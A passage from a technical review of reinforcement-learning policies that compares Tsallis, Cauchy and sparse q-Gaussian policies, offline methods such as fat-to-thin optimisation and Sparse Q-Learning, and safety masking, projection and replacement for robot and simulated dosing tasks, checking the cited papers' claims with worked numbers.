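Lee, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning and Its Application to Soft Mobile Robots*, got their best results with an index near 1.5. They kept the Gaussian policy of Soft Actor-Critic and changed only the entropy bonus. In terms of the entropy index $p$ (1 for the Shannon bonus, 2 for the sparse one), the bonus for an action is

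$$\frac{1-\pi(a \mid s)^{p-1}}{p-1}$$

The policy itself was Gaussian, so every action had nonzero density. The experiment therefore tests how much a bonus should encourage randomness, not what happens when a policy excludes actions.

The researchers tested indices from 0.5 to 5 on four simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each. An index of 1.5 did best on HalfCheetah and Ant, and 1.2 did best on Humanoid. On Pusher, final scores were similar for every index. Values below 1 generally did poorly because they kept the policy too random. At 2 and above, the bonus encouraged rare actions too little, and policies converged too early to poor solutions.

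The number of action dimensions may also matter. Humanoid has 17, so a Gaussian's density at its centre is the product of 17 densities. Reducing each standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.2 raises that product from about 0.02 to 125,000. This lowers the Shannon bonus at the centre by about 16, the bonus with $p=1.2$ by about 50, and the sparse bonus by about 125,000. This might explain why Humanoid worked best with a lower index, though Lee and colleagues don't suggest this.

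To avoid searching for the best index, they also tried raising it linearly from $p=1$ (the Shannon bonus) to $p=2$ (the sparse bonus), with an update every 5,000 steps. This is meant to encourage broad exploration early and let the policy concentrate on good actions later. The schedule performed about as well as the best fixed index on every task except Humanoid. They also prove that a version with exact calculations converges to the best policy for the original reward if the index grows without limit.

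The researchers then trained a real robot, with three soft, air-driven vibrating actuators and a motor that spins a plate, to travel in a straight line to a target. Fast learning matters here because soft materials can degrade if a robot exceeds their limits. With the schedule, the robot could reach any target after about 1,500 steps, or 30 minutes of training. Over five trials of 2,500 steps, it learned faster and earned more reward with the schedule than with a fixed index of 1.5 or either of two versions of Soft Actor-Critic.

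It isn't clear that the change of index caused this gain. One Soft Actor-Critic version used a fixed temperature, and the other adjusted its temperature to keep entropy above a set level. Neither steadily reduced the Shannon bonus during training. A version that did would also allow broad exploration followed by more consistent behaviour, so it would be a fairer comparison for the schedule. The team also tested the robot using only the mean action, so its final scores are weak evidence of how safe its random actions were during training.

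### Heavier tails for rare rewards

The case for heavier tails is strongest when rewards are rare, because an agent learns almost nothing until it happens to reach one. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Continuous Control Robotics via Heavy-Tailed Policies* proposes a Cauchy policy for such tasks.

In the paper's simplest task, an agent starts at 0.9 on a line from 0 to 1, moves by at most 0.1 per step, and earns a reward only when it reaches 0. An agent that moves left or right at random needs about 2,500 steps on average to get there if each step has length 0.02, and about 100 if each has length 0.1. A Cauchy policy takes large steps more often than a Gaussian of the same scale, and it earned the most reward of the distributions the researchers tried.

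They also tested a car that could take a reward of 10 or cross the landscape for a reward of 500, and a pendulum that earned a reward only within two degrees of its target. The Cauchy method earned the most on both. In a version of Hopper that gave a reward only after the robot had moved more than two units forward, its policy kept the robot hopping for 500 steps, compared with 50 for a Gaussian policy. But the agents in this comparison also learned from demonstrations, so the result doesn't show how well a Cauchy policy explores without them.

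Simply replacing the Gaussian with a Cauchy distribution made results vary widely between runs. To stabilise training, the researchers combined each new gradient estimate with earlier ones:

$$g_k = G_k + (1-\beta)\left(g_{k-1}-G'_k\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much earlier estimates count. $G_k$ comes from trials with the current policy, and $G'_k$ comes from new trials with the previous policy. If the same random events affect both estimates, much of their noise cancels. If the trials are independent and $\beta=0.2$, the variance settles at about 4.6 times that of a single estimate. The full method worked on the tasks in these experiments, but the paper doesn't prove that it converges. Each update also needs two sets of trials.

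The more serious drawback is the safety risk from extreme actions, which the paper also lists as a downside. In the earlier dosing example, a Gaussian policy gave a harmful dose about 0.8 times per 1,000 decisions. A Cauchy policy with the same centre and the same range for the middle half of its doses would give about 126 per 1,000.

A mixture of several Gaussians can also widen exploration. He and colleagues cite earlier evidence that heavy-tailed policies may improve learning by exploring better, and they present mixtures as a complementary approach. A mixture can keep trying two or more promising regions without spreading probability far beyond them. With an improved gradient estimate, mixtures did about as well as single Gaussians across a large set of benchmarks, and better on some tasks with few intermediate rewards, the situation for which others proposed the Cauchy policy.

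### Separating shape from spread

Many of these comparisons change the spread of a policy along with its shape. At the same value of $\sigma$, the sparse q-Gaussian with $q=0$ has a standard deviation 37% smaller than the Gaussian's, and the Cauchy distribution has no finite standard deviation. The table shows how often each policy, when centred at 0, gives an action at or beyond the limits of −1 and 1.

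| $\sigma$ | Sparse q-Gaussian | Gaussian | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 31.7% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.6% | 29.5% |
| 0.1 | 0 | Almost 0 | 6.3% |

After clipping, the Cauchy policy at $\sigma=0.1$ applies the maximum action about once every 16 steps, while the Gaussian essentially never does. In Mountain Car or the task on a line, those full-strength actions may be what the agent needs. A Gaussian with a larger $\sigma$, or one that occasionally takes a maximum action at random, might do just as well. Zhu and colleagues let training adjust the spread and tuned each policy separately, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also used different numbers of search runs for different policies.

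Two policies with the same range can also behave differently when training adjusts their spread. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) compared a truncated Gaussian with a tanh-squashed one, using Soft Actor-Critic on four difficult tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids. Over five seeds, the truncated Gaussian was much more stable. When the squashed policy learned its own spread, its actions moved towards the limits and training collapsed. Both policies excluded the same actions, so the difference must have come from how they behaved inside the range.

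Results also depend on the benchmark. Shah and colleagues note that Soft Actor-Critic, which uses a squashed Gaussian policy, does very well on one popular set of simulated robots and generally poorly on another. A result from three small tasks may not carry over to a robot with dozens of joints. They also warn that details such as update schedules and clipping can reverse a study's conclusions.

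These studies mostly measured reward and learning speed, not how often an agent did something dangerous. The closest to a safety test was a grid world in *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning*, where hitting a moving obstacle brought a large penalty. Over ten runs, the repaired sparsemax agent did better than the original Tsallis-DQN, but softmax Munchausen DQN learned faster than either. The sparse agents in that paper still took some actions completely at random, so they could take an action even when sparsemax gave it zero probability.

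## Learning a sparse policy from recorded data

An agent that learns offline collects no new data, so a sparse policy can't limit its exploration. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Tsallis Regularization* (Zhu, Schlegel and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to try sparse methods offline, although they had often done poorly online. But most offline methods raise the log-probability of recorded actions. If a sparse policy gives one of those actions zero probability, its log-probability is minus infinity and training breaks down. *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization*, by Lingwei Zhu, Han Wang and Yukie Nagai, avoids this by fitting a heavy-tailed policy to the recorded data and then fitting a sparse policy to the heavy-tailed one. On simulated robots, the sparse policy and the heavy-tailed policy alone both did about as well as leading methods.

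### Missing from the record or missing from the policy

The best-known difficulty of offline learning is estimating the value of actions missing from the data. If no patient in a record received 12 units of insulin, a neural network still produces a value for that dose, and the value may be far too high. An offline agent can't correct the estimate by trying the dose, as an online agent would, so its policy drifts towards the dose, and the Bellman equation carries the error back to earlier states. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this overestimation as the main challenge of offline learning.

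A sparse policy adds another difficulty, because the recorded data can include out-of-support actions, to which the policy being trained gives zero probability. This is the reverse of the coverage problem in policy evaluation, which came from actions missing from the data.

### An infinite loss

Many offline methods minimise the forward KL divergence from a target policy to the trained one. If the target is the behaviour policy, the only part that depends on the trained policy's parameters $\theta$ is

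$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the record. Suppose the policy is a q-Gaussian with $q=0$, centre 0 and $\sigma=0.5$, so that its support runs from −0.71 to 0.71. Recorded actions of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 then have losses of 0.02, 0.63 and infinity. A Gaussian with the same $\sigma$ has losses of 0.31, 0.73 and 2.23. A single out-of-support action in a batch of 256 makes the average loss of the whole batch infinite.

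The loss is finite only if the policy's support covers every recorded action, so even a perfect optimiser would have to give positive probability to the worst mistakes in the record. Giving bad actions a smaller weight in the loss doesn't help unless that weight is exactly zero, because any positive weight times an infinite loss is still infinite.

### Discarding, replacing and reversing

The simplest fix is to discard recorded actions outside the policy's support. In the example, if the best recorded actions are near 1.5, the update excludes them and nothing moves the policy towards them. Zhu and colleagues compared q-exponential policies and found that discarding these actions led to extremely slow learning or none.

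Zhu and colleagues proposed replacing each recorded action that has zero probability under the current policy with the nearest of a batch of actions sampled from that policy. A recorded action of 1.0 might become 0.6, which moves the policy in the right direction, but the update then raises the probability of 0.6 because of a result that 1.0 produced. The replacement helped little offline, and the sparse q-Gaussian did so poorly there that they left it out of their offline results.

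Replacement works less well as the number of action dimensions grows. *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization* attributes this to samples concentrating inside the support, away from its edge. This explanation seems wrong for a joint q-Gaussian with $q=0$, whose samples move closer to the edge as dimensions are added. By the sampling rule given earlier, their average squared distance from the centre is $N/(N+4)$ of the maximum for $N$ dimensions, which rises from 20% with one motor to 60% with six. Finding a sample in the right direction is the harder part, because the share of random directions within 30 degrees of a given direction falls from one in six with two motors to about one in 170 with six.

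Zhu and colleagues suggest projecting each out-of-support action exactly onto the edge of the support. At $q=0$ that would not be enough, because the density at the edge is also zero. The projection would have to place the action slightly inside the support, where the slope of the log-density is very large.

Another option is to reverse the KL divergence and draw actions from the trained policy:

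$$D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\ln\pi_\theta(a \mid s)-\ln\pi_0(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the behaviour policy, which the program has to estimate. Every sampled action now lies in the trained policy's support, so the first logarithm is always finite. In a 10-seed test on recorded HalfCheetah data, both this method and replacement did much worse than fat-to-thin optimisation. Zhu, Wang and Nagai suspect that samples from a sparse policy stay too close to its centre to produce useful updates. The loss also contains no action values, so even a perfect solution would only imitate some of the recorded behaviour.

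### How fat-to-thin optimisation works

The method keeps two policies. The "fat" proposal is a q-Gaussian with $q=2$, which has heavy tails and gives every recorded action positive density. The "thin" actor is a q-Gaussian with $q=0$, and it alone acts after training. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw states and actions from the record, and estimate each action's value $Q(s,a)$ and each state's value $V(s)$.
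2. Update the proposal to make the better recorded actions more probable.
3. Copy the proposal's centre to the actor.
4. Draw new actions from the actor, and use them to bring the actor closer to the proposal.

The proposal's loss is the forward loss with a weight for each recorded action:

$$L_{\text{fat}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-w(s,a)\ln\pi_{\text{fat}}(a \mid s)\right], \qquad w(s,a) = \max\left(0,\ 1+\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\tau}\right)$$

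Tsallis Advantage Weighted Actor-Critic (TAWAC) uses this weight at $q'=0$. The difference $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ is the action's advantage. Older methods instead use the exponential of the advantage, which is always positive.

| Advantage, in units of $\tau$ | Fat-to-thin weight | Exponential weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 148 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.14 |

The proposal isn't trained on actions with zero weight, but its tails still give them positive probability.

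The actor minimises an estimate of the reverse KL divergence from itself to the proposal. Writing $\rho(b) = \pi_{\text{fat}}(b \mid s)/\pi_{\text{thin}}(b \mid s)$ for an action $b$ drawn from the actor, the loss is

$$L_{\text{thin}} = \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\text{thin}}}\left[\rho(b)-1-\ln\rho(b)\right]$$

This is finite because the proposal has positive density everywhere the actor does. The paper describes it as an unbiased estimate of the divergence, but that requires $\rho$ to average 1. For a sparse actor, $\rho$ averages only the share of the proposal's probability that lies inside the actor's support, and so

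$$L_{\text{thin}} = D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{thin}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{fat}}) - P_{\text{fat}}(\text{outside the actor's support})$$

The extra term favours a narrower actor. Suppose the action has one dimension and the actor and proposal have the same centre. Minimising the true divergence would put the actor's edges about 3.3 half-widths from the centre, where a half-width is the distance at which the proposal's density falls to half its peak, and would cut off 19% of the proposal's probability. Minimising the printed loss puts the edges at about 2.3 half-widths and cuts off 26%.

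Each update begins by overwriting the actor's centre, so the actor's own loss mainly sets its spread. The edges of its support therefore depend on how widely the proposal spreads, and the calculation uses no separate information about dangerous actions.

(The paper also misprints a formula for drawing samples. To get a q-Gaussian with index $q$, the sampler needs the index $(q+1)/(3-q)$, not $(q-1)/(3-q)$. As printed, it would draw the actor's actions from a flatter distribution with $q=-3$.)

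### The dosing test

Zhu, Wang and Nagai first tested fat-to-thin optimisation on Environment IV, the hardest of Li and colleagues' dosing simulations. They ran every method with 10 seeds on a dataset of 50 trajectories, each 24 steps long. Fat-to-thin optimisation scored highest. Its actor learned to choose from a narrow range of doses, while most of the other methods, which used squashed Gaussians, continued to choose from a wide range.

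Wide randomness can't explain all of the difference, because Sparse Q-Learning, described below, also scored lower even though its policy had collapsed to almost a single dose. It must have chosen worse doses. The paper attributes the other methods' poor scores to their squashed Gaussians but makes an exception for Supported Policy Optimization, although a plot caption lists it among the methods that use one.

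The test is weak evidence about safety. The researchers define danger as a cumulative dose above a set threshold and say that the reward accounts for it, but the printed reward has no threshold. In an appendix, they say that the rewards never fell to zero and infer that the policy caused no danger, but this is hard to reconcile with the learning curves, where the scores are mostly negative. They did not count how many doses were harmful. They acknowledge that a higher reward doesn't always mean a safer policy and leave cases where reward and safety conflict to later work.

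The recorded doses were uniformly random, as in Li and colleagues' experiments. The value estimates for dangerous doses would be much less reliable if they were learned from a hospital's records.

### Nine sets of robot data

The second test used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated robots. It covered HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with three datasets for each:

- "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent.
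- "Medium-replay" data contain everything that agent experienced up to that point in its training.
- "Medium-expert" data combine the medium data with data from a fully trained agent.

Over 10 seeds and a million training steps, fat-to-thin optimisation was competitive with the best of six other methods and sometimes beat them. The paper shows the scores as curves, without a table of final values.

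The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time. Training the actor with the loss from Supported Policy Optimization gave similar scores, slightly higher on three datasets. Replacing the heavy-tailed proposal with a squashed Gaussian lowered the scores on most datasets. The researchers call this drop significant in the main text, but in the appendix they describe the original as only slightly better overall. Using the heavy-tailed proposal alone to choose actions, without the sparse actor, gave roughly the same scores as the full method.

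The second policy also slows training. A million steps took about 15 hours, compared with 6 for Implicit Q-Learning, 6.5 for TAWAC and 8.5 for In-sample Actor-Critic. After training, only the actor runs, so choosing an action takes about as long as with a Gaussian policy.

Zhu and colleagues also found a benefit from heavy tails in offline experiments, where they tried several policies with four algorithms on the same kind of data. Averaged over environments, Student's t consistently matched or beat the Gaussian, and it beat the squashed Gaussian by up to about 20%. The q-Gaussian with $q=2$ did especially well with TAWAC but poorly with In-sample Actor-Critic. Heavy tails may help here by limiting the damage from a few odd actions in the record, which is unrelated to exploration. By the earlier slope formula for Student's t, a distant action moves the centre of a heavy-tailed policy much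 less than it moves a Gaussian's.

### Whether full support is necessary

Zhu, Wang and Nagai conclude from the robot results that "full-support randomness might not be necessary" and that randomness within a limited region could be preferable. The results support the first claim well for the policy that acts after offline training, because removing the tails didn't lower the scores. On real equipment, removing the tails would also remove rare extreme actions.

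The results don't show that full support is unnecessary for learning, because the method depends on a full-support proposal, the only policy trained directly on the recorded data. The agents that produced the data also explored. D4RL's data come from Soft Actor-Critic, whose squashed Gaussian policy can choose any action in the allowed range.

The results also don't show that limited randomness is better than none. The ablations don't include an agent that always takes the proposal's central action. These simulated tasks are deterministic, and Zhu and colleagues treat a wide policy on them as a sign that training has failed to find the best action. Supported Policy Optimization learns a policy with no randomness and does very well on the same tasks.

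In their conclusion, Zhu, Wang and Nagai leave open what sparse policies contribute to safety offline and how much exploration they give up online.

### Keeping a policy within the data

In other offline methods, "support" means the behaviour policy's support, which is the set of actions that the recorded data could contain. A support constraint requires the new policy to give zero probability to any action outside that set. It is looser than a penalty on the distance between the two policies. If the behaviour policy takes the best action 1% of the time, a policy that always takes it has a reverse KL divergence of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ from the behaviour policy. A distance penalty strongly discourages this new policy, but a support constraint allows it. *LASER* (2026) notes that, depending on the distance used, such penalties may also fail to prevent unseen actions. *Policy Constraint by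 Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore applies a penalty outside the data's support and none inside it.

Implicit Q-Learning, from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), avoids unseen actions when it estimates values. It chooses $V(s)$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\big|\omega-\mathbf{1}(Q(s,a)<V(s))\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\right]$$

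where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With $\omega$ above one half, recorded actions better than $V(s)$ count for more than worse ones. If half of the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, $V(s)$ is 5 at $\omega=0.5$ and 9 at $\omega=0.9$. As $\omega$ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the value of the best action in the data's support, a limit that *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) also uses. The method never needs a value for an action that the record lacks.

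### Sparse Q-Learning

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Offline RL with No OOD Actions* (OOD stands for out-of-distribution), derive a policy that excludes both unrecorded actions and bad recorded ones. They subtract a penalty of $\alpha\left(\pi/\pi_0-1\right)$ from the reward, and the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\cdot\max\left(0,\ \frac12+\frac{Q(s,a)-U(s)}{2\alpha}\right)$$

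where $U(s)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The first factor is zero for any action the behaviour policy never takes, and the second is zero for any action worth less than $U(s)-\alpha$.

Suppose the behaviour policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the actions have values 1, 2 and −3, and $\alpha=1$. Then $U=-0.125$, and the new policy's probabilities are 0.53, 0.47 and 0. At $\alpha=0.1$, the new policy always takes the second action. A fourth action that the behaviour policy never took would get zero probability even if its true value were 100.

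The practical algorithm makes two approximations. The first avoids training a third network by assuming that the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_0$ averages 1 under the new policy. This is exact only if the new policy and the behaviour policy are identical. In the example with $\alpha=1$, the average is 1.30, and for a policy that always takes the second action it is 3.3.

The other approximation affects the support directly. The algorithm fits the policy by raising the log-probability of recorded actions, giving zero weight to those whose value is far below $V(s)$. *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization* points out that Sparse Q-Learning uses a Gaussian for this policy. The Gaussian keeps the loss finite but restores positive density to every action the theory excludes.

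### Tsallis-regularised learning

TAWAC reaches almost the same training rule by penalising the Tsallis KL divergence from the behaviour policy, which generalises the ordinary KL divergence. Zhu, Schlegel and colleagues use the opposite convention for the index $q$, so their $q=2$ is $q=0$ here. At that setting, they recover the policy loss of Sparse Q-Learning. TAWAC also drops bad actions from the loss while using a Gaussian policy.

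They used data from four simulated robots to compare it with AWAC, which differs mainly in using exponential weights. The table shows their reported final scores averaged over the four robots, on a scale where a fully trained agent scores about 100.

| Data | Exponential weights (AWAC) | Weights that can reach zero (TAWAC) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 66 | 110 |
| Medium-expert | 53 | 104 |
| Medium-replay | 65 | 77 |

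Zhu, Schlegel and colleagues attribute the gain to the sparsity of the weights, but how fast the weights grow with the advantage may matter more. If the gain came mainly from dropping bad actions, one would expect it to be largest on medium-replay data, which contain the most early mistakes, but it is smallest there. AWAC's exponential gives an action with an advantage of $5\tau$ a weight of 148, compared with 6 under the sparse rule, so a few overestimated actions can dominate AWAC's updates. The paper also mentions unstable gradients from the exponential.

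According to the text, TAWAC had the best score on 8 of 12 datasets. In the table, it has the highest average on 6 and is within 0.6 points of the highest on 2 more.

### Supported Policy Optimization

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, count an action as supported if the behaviour policy's density there exceeds a threshold. They train a separate network to estimate that density and then learn a policy $\pi(s)$ that names one action per state, minimising

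$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-Q(s,\pi(s))-\lambda\ln\pi_0(\pi(s) \mid s)\right]$$

A higher $\lambda$ keeps the policy closer to actions that are common in the recorded data. The loss uses the logarithm of the behaviour policy's density, so it does not become infinite when the trained policy gives a recorded action zero probability.

The penalty limits the average log-density over states, which doesn't guarantee a supported action in every state. A policy whose actions have a log-density of −1 in 90% of states and −11 in the rest has an average of −2, but its actions in the other 10% have a density of only about 0.00002.

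On the nine D4RL datasets used in the fat-to-thin tests, the method scored a total of 773.0 over 10 seeds, compared with 692.4 for Implicit Q-Learning. Versions with a stochastic policy did about as well on most of these datasets but poorly on harder maze tasks. Without an entropy bonus, the stochastic policy soon became almost deterministic.

Wu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by running candidate policies in the simulator, which they name as a limitation. Choosing it the same way in practice would mean trying several policies on patients, a safety risk that learning from records is meant to avoid.

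Agents also continued learning online in the maze tasks, with $\lambda$ lowered to a fifth of its original value. Over a million further steps, their total score on six mazes rose from 367.8 to 569.0, while Implicit Q-Learning's rose from 378.6 to 490.4. A support limit that suits recorded data can therefore be loosened once the agent can test new actions.

### PIQL and later work

*PIQL* (Han, Afifi and Marot, 2026) extends Implicit Q-Learning by replacing the fixed $\omega$ with a number that rises as the new policy and the behaviour policy become more alike, and by replacing its distance-like constraint with a support constraint. On the same nine datasets, PIQL totalled 738.9 over five seeds, which is higher than Implicit Q-Learning's total but lower than the one Wu and colleagues reported. The PIQL comparison leaves out Wu and colleagues' result.

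PIQL also had the highest total on NeoRL2, a newer benchmark with limited data from more realistic tasks. On its simulated diabetes task, PIQL scored 82.1, compared with 75.1 for imitation alone and 73.9 for the recorded decisions. Several methods that imitate those decisions less closely scored between 8 and 35, so departing from them can give much worse results in a medical task.

Han and colleagues define their constraint as giving zero probability to every action the behaviour policy never takes. Their trained policy is Gaussian, however, so it has positive density everywhere. The constraint shapes what the policy learns, but the policy can still, on rare occasions, sample an action far outside the data.

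| Method | What it excludes during training | Policy that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-Learning | Unrecorded actions, when estimating values | Gaussian |
| Sparse Q-Learning and TAWAC | Bad recorded actions, by giving them zero weight | Gaussian |
| PIQL | Unrecorded actions, through its support constraint | Gaussian |
| Supported Policy Optimization | Actions rare in the record, by a penalty | One action per state |
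| Fat-to-thin optimisation | Bad recorded actions, by giving them zero weight | Sparse q-Gaussian |

Fat-to-thin optimisation is the only method in the table whose final policy is both random and sparse, but its support may not match that of the data. If some recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a q-Gaussian wide enough to cover both routes also gives positive probability to driving into the obstacle. A policy whose support has two separate regions, like the one in Li and colleagues' theory, could exclude that middle region.

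As of late 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated fat-to-thin optimisation or published a direct successor. The newer methods for learning from recorded data use support constraints instead, which address unreliable value estimates more directly than a sparse distribution does.

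## Restricting the support by a safety rule

A policy can give an action zero probability because the learner estimates that the action is poor, or because a rule that doesn't depend on those estimates forbids it. Sparsemax and the drug-dose screening by Li and colleagues exclude actions for the first reason. Only such a rule can protect an agent whose estimates are wrong. But someone has to know enough about the environment to write the rule, and a rule that is too strict can permanently exclude the best safe action.

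### A wrong estimate in a two-state problem

Suppose the office robot is either working or broken, and a broken robot earns no further reward. A working robot can take the corridor, which earns a reward of 1 per trip, or the staircase, which earns 2 but has a 20% chance of breaking the robot. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the corridor is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and always taking the staircase is worth $2/(1-0.9\times0.8) \approx 7.1$.

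If the robot tries the staircase three times, it has a 51% chance of not falling. In that case it estimates the risk as zero, so it values the staircase at 20 and the corridor at $1 + 0.9\times20 = 19$. At any temperature up to 1, sparsemax then gives the staircase probability 1 and the corridor zero, so the robot has an 89% chance of breaking within its next ten trips.

Softmax at temperature 1 does only a little better with the same estimates. The robot takes the staircase 73% of the time and has a 79% chance of breaking within ten trips. A rule that bans the staircase reduces that chance to zero, whatever the robot's estimates are.

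### What a safety rule needs to know

A fixed action range is the simplest safety rule, but whether an action is safe usually depends on the state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes methods that test each action against a model of the environment. The test may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one. The model can be simpler than the real environment as long as it covers everything that could happen there, including disturbances and sensor errors.

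A safety rule has to look further ahead than the next state. Suppose the robot is heading for the staircase at 3 metres per second and can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared. It needs $3^2/(2\times2) = 2.25$ metres to stop. If it is 2 metres from the edge, it hasn't fallen yet, but every available action leads to a fall. A policy can't give all of its actions zero probability, so the rule can prevent the fall only by making the robot slow down earlier.

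The usual solution is to accept an action only if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one acceptable action. An agent that starts in a safe state with an acceptable action will then always have one available. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also requires an exploring agent to be able to return to the states it already knows are safe. Without this condition, a robot could roll down a ramp into a closed room, where it might be unharmed but couldn't explore any further.

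A way back can also disappear, for example when a building's doors are locked at night. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) therefore applies the reachability and return requirements to sets of safe states that change over time.

The guarantee fails if the model is wrong, for example if a wet floor halves the robot's braking. The agent then needs a fallback. Some controllers keep the last plan that passed the test and follow it when they can't find a new one, which helps only if the old plan still works.

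Finding the safe states can take a lot of computation. Krasowski and colleagues note that one exact method becomes impractical with more than four state variables. Methods that use simpler shapes handle larger systems, but they may reject more safe actions.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods for enforcing a rule into three groups.

*Replacement* tests the action the policy proposes and substitutes a safe one if it fails. This method requires the least knowledge, because one backup action, such as braking, is enough. Some versions instead pick a random safe action, which requires a way to sample from the safe set.

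*Projection* replaces an unsafe proposed action with the nearest safe one. It needs a description of the safe set that an optimiser can use, and the set must be convex (without dents or gaps) to guarantee a single nearest action.

*Masking* restricts the policy to safe actions. It requires knowing the whole safe set, or a large part of it, before selecting an action. With a finite list of actions, a program can test them one by one. With continuous actions, the program can truncate the policy to the safe set or rescale the full action range to fit inside that set.

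The methods explore differently. Suppose a steering policy is a Gaussian with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.4. The full range is −1 to 1, but only actions from −0.5 to 0.5 are safe at the current speed, so about 60% of draws are unsafe.

| Method | What happens to a draw of 0.8 | Exactly 0.5 | From 0.4 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | Becomes a random safe action | 0 | 15% |
| Projection | Becomes 0.5 | 60% | 69% |
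| Masking by rescaling | Becomes 0.4 | 16% | 31% |
| Masking by truncation | Cannot occur | 0 | 23% |

(Rescaling first clips draws to the full range, which is why some land exactly on 0.5.)

With projection, most of the actions tried are on the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left few safe actions at the next step. Random replacement draws actions from the whole safe set, but it keeps adding random actions as long as the policy proposes unsafe ones, even late in training.

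A mask can also be combined with a sparse policy. In the earlier four-action example, the scaled values were 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and −1.0, and sparsemax excluded the last two actions. If a safety rule bans the first action, sparsemax assigns the remaining actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The third action now has positive probability because sparsemax no longer compares it with the banned one.

### How each method changes the gradient

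Masking a softmax policy over a finite set of actions sets the banned actions' probabilities to zero and rescales the others. The gradient with respect to a banned action's score is then zero, so training doesn't directly change that score. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that the resulting gradient is still a valid policy gradient. In its experiments, masking still worked well as the number of invalid actions grew, while agents that were penalized for invalid actions sometimes struggled to find even their first reward.

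The agents in that study still behaved usefully after the researchers removed the mask. But a safety mask has to stay in place after training, because a masked agent never receives a signal that a banned action is bad.

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, developed masks for continuous actions with safe sets of more complicated shapes. Their ray mask moves each action $a$ along a straight line towards the centre $c$ of the safe set:

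$$a' = c + \frac{d_{\text{safe}}(a)}{d_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a-c)$$

Here $d_{\text{safe}}$ and $d_{\text{all}}$ are the distances from $c$, in the direction of $a$, to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full range. The mapping is one-to-one and doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient of the log-probability with respect to those parameters is the same as for the original draw. With the generator mask, the policy chooses a point in a cube, and a matrix maps that point onto the safe set.

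For truncation, the 2024 study used the untruncated formulas, a shortcut that Stolz and colleagues criticised in their 2025 work on truncated policies. When they tested it, PPO and Soft Actor-Critic both failed to learn a three-dimensional navigation task. Soft Actor-Critic did best on that task with an approximation of the normalising constant. The shortcut did slightly better than the approximations in one case, PPO on a quadrotor task with a many-sided safe set.

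Projection can remove the learning signal altogether. If the safe limit is 0.5 and a deterministic policy proposes $u = 0.8$, the executed action is $\Phi(u) = \min(u, 0.5)$. A small change in $u$ doesn't change the executed action, so the gradient through the projection is zero, even if the best action is 0.2. With several action dimensions, the gradient vanishes only in the directions that the projection removes.

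*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of handling this problem. A designer can treat the projection as part of the environment, so that the agent learns the value of its proposals, or as part of the policy, so that the gradient passes through the projection. The two give identical updates for stochastic policies trained with a value estimate that depends only on the state. For deterministic policies, the gradient through the projection always loses its components in the directions the projection blocks. A learned value of proposals should also be flat in those directions, but errors in the value network can leave some slope.

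A common remedy is to subtract a penalty of $w\,\|u-\Phi(u)\|^2$ from the reward. With $w=1$, the penalty contributes a slope of −0.6 at a proposal of 0.8, which pulls the proposal back towards 0.5. The penalty also affects safe stochastic policies. A Gaussian centred on the limit incurs the penalty on half of its draws, so training moves its centre inward.

Markgraf and colleagues used TD3 to compare treating the projection as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy, on four simulated tasks with seven training runs each. Without a remedy, the environment approach was clearly better on three tasks and similar on the fourth. With remedies, the best version of the policy approach matched or beat the environment approach with penalties on every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

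Random replacement creates a similar flat region, because every unsafe proposal leads to the same distribution of safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues found that penalizing unsafe proposals helped here too, but that training on the substituted action made replacement perform worse. The decline was clearest with PPO, which assumes that its data come from the current policy.

### Violations and returns in experiments

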